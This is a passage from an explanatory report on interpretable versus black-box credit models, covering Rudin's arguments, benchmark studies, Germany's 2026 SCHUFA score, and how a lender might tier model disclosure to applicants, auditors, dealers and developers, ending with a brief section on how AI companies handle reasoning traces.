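She calls it a myth that accuracy requires a black box. When the data consist of meaningful features, as loan applications do, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

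The credit scoring company FICO held a public challenge in 2018 that asked teams to train a black-box model on the HELOC data and explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and reported accuracy close to that of black-box models. The result is encouraging for lenders, but it comes from one dataset, with 23 features that credit specialists had already prepared.

Newer comparisons are mixed. Explainable Boosting Machines ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular method based on many decision trees, on the regression datasets in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026). These machines add up a learned curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. But *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) notes that neural networks restricted to adding up one curve per feature often do worse than XGBoost. *XNNTab* (2025) describes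 a partly neural model that beat interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested but tied with logistic regression on one.

The largest of these studies, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It found a predictable ranking of the methods for regression but no stable ranking for classification. Approving or refusing a loan is classification, so a lender has to run the comparison on its own records.

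An interpretable model can also be too complicated to check. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the curves in some supposedly transparent models are so irregular that nobody can compare them with what experts know. His model restricts the curves for pairs of features to a simple shape, and its accuracy on six datasets was comparable to that of standard additive models.

Rudin's argument about errors draws on COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three. In a 2021 talk, Rudin said that a parole board had turned down Glenn Rodriguez because of a miscalculated score. A three-rule model based on age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

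Showing people the data a model uses about them would expose many typing errors without revealing any weights, but it wouldn't expose a fault in the model itself. During the 2018 California wildfires, a secret model from BreezoMeter rated the air "good" while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin points out that outsiders can't learn why.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be the model, or in this report's terms, a functionally equivalent copy. This applies to explanations meant to describe the whole model, whereas a counterfactual for one applicant can be exactly right and still leave most of the model unknown.

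She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She concedes that applying this too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful models. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender can do this voluntarily, and it is worth doing before spending money to keep a model secret.

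### A published credit score

A large test of openness began in Germany in March 2026, when the credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a score with 12 criteria that people can recalculate themselves. The old method used about 250 data attributes, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet* reports that 83% of people stayed in the same score class as under the old score for banks. That figure doesn't show which score predicts repayment better.

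Several of the criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest bank contract and how long they have lived at their current address, are hard to change quickly, so they are well suited to a public formula.

The new score has not replaced the secret ones. SCHUFA says that about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores have switched, and it expects about half of all customers to use the new score by the end of 2026 (*Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*). Hesse reported in *Neuer Schufa-Score* (30 September 2026) that journalists had found further models alongside the public one, including a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA has rejected the criticism, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). An applicant who recalculates the public score may not be checking the one that a mortgage lender used.

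### A lender with 30 features

Between full secrecy and full publication, a lender can give each recipient a different amount of detail. Take a lender whose model has the same form as the loan model but 30 features:

score = 2 · income − 3 · debt + 6 · savings + 27 more terms + constant

The formula contains 31 numbers. With the methods described earlier, an outsider can approximate the approval rule from about 300 labels or recover it exactly from one straight-line counterfactual. Recovering the whole formula takes 31 scores or two responses with SHAP values.

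This lender should keep the formula unpublished for now, because applicants can cheaply inflate some of the features, such as savings on the day of the application. It should publish if a shorter model that uses only verified features predicts repayment equally well on its own records. Until then, it could divide the information as follows:

| Recipient | What they need | Requests they can make | What the lender provides | What they could rebuild |
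|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Reasons they can check and act on | One or two a year | The data used, up to four reasons and one counterfactual | One point on the decision boundary |
| Regulator or auditor | Evidence that the model works as the lender claims | As many as they like | The formula, test results and a working copy | Everything |
| Business customer, such as a car dealer | Quick decisions to pass on to buyers | 5,000 a month | The decision and ranked reasons | A close approximation of the approval rule |
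| Internal developer | The causes of errors | As many as they like | The model, with gradients and SHAP values | Everything |

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who scores −1.2. Either raising savings by 0.2 or cutting debt by 0.4 would be enough for approval. The savings change is smaller, but the lender should suggest the debt change because a credit bureau can confirm it and the applicant can't fake it temporarily. The lender must still list savings among the reasons for refusal if savings lowered the score most.

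Thirty applicants could still pool their letters and work out the approval rule, as three could with the smaller model. Oksuz and colleagues call it "secondary disclosure" when an explanation made for one person reaches someone else. The lender should accept this risk, because letters vague enough to prevent it would be useless to the applicants.

The lender can check its choice of feature against its own loan outcomes. If people who cut their debt after a refusal default more often than other borrowers with the same score, applicants are gaming the suggestion, and the lender should build the counterfactual around a different verified feature.

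A regulator or auditor who sees only letters can't tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones, or whether the model treats some rare group of applicants badly. They need the formula and the freedom to test invented applicants. Rounding the answers or limiting requests would make the audit worse without protecting anything, since the auditor already has all 31 numbers in the formula. The lender has to rely on a duty of confidentiality instead. If the auditor has no binding duty, or also advises a competitor, the lender should provide access only on its own machines and let the auditor take away findings but not the formula.

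**The business customer.** A dealer who sends 5,000 applications a month can approximate the approval rule from the decisions alone. Withholding explanations can't keep the rule secret, so the lender needs a contract that forbids copying it. The lender should also verify the application data, because the dealer has a reason to inflate it and sees enough decisions to learn what gets approved. The lender can give this dealer ranked reasons, which add little to what the dealer can already learn and help buyers understand a refusal.

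The lender should withhold the score, because the dealer doesn't need it and could use it to recover the exact formula. If the dealer uses the probability of repayment to set interest rates, the lender has to send the score. Withholding the SHAP values would then only raise the number of requests needed to recover the formula from two to 31. At 5,000 requests a month, that increase is too small to justify withholding them. It might be large enough with a neural network, so the lender would have to measure how much more the SHAP values leak before deciding.

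Internal developers should get explanations without rounding or padding, because they need the exact values to find faults and already have access to the weights. Oksuz and colleagues treat such privileged access as a separate route for attacks, so the lender should log who uses it. If the debugging output contains customers' records, for example as background data for SHAP, the lender should remove those records or limit access to staff who need them.

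### Reasoning traces from language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice about reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw traces. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its Claude 4 models, customers receive a summary of the trace, to prevent misuse. Unlike a gradient or an exact counterfactual, a trace doesn't give an outsider an equation to solve for the weights. It also may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. But a copy trained on it can learn the intermediate steps as well as the answer. A summary leaves out many of those steps, which makes copying harder but also makes it harder for a customer to find where an answer went wrong.
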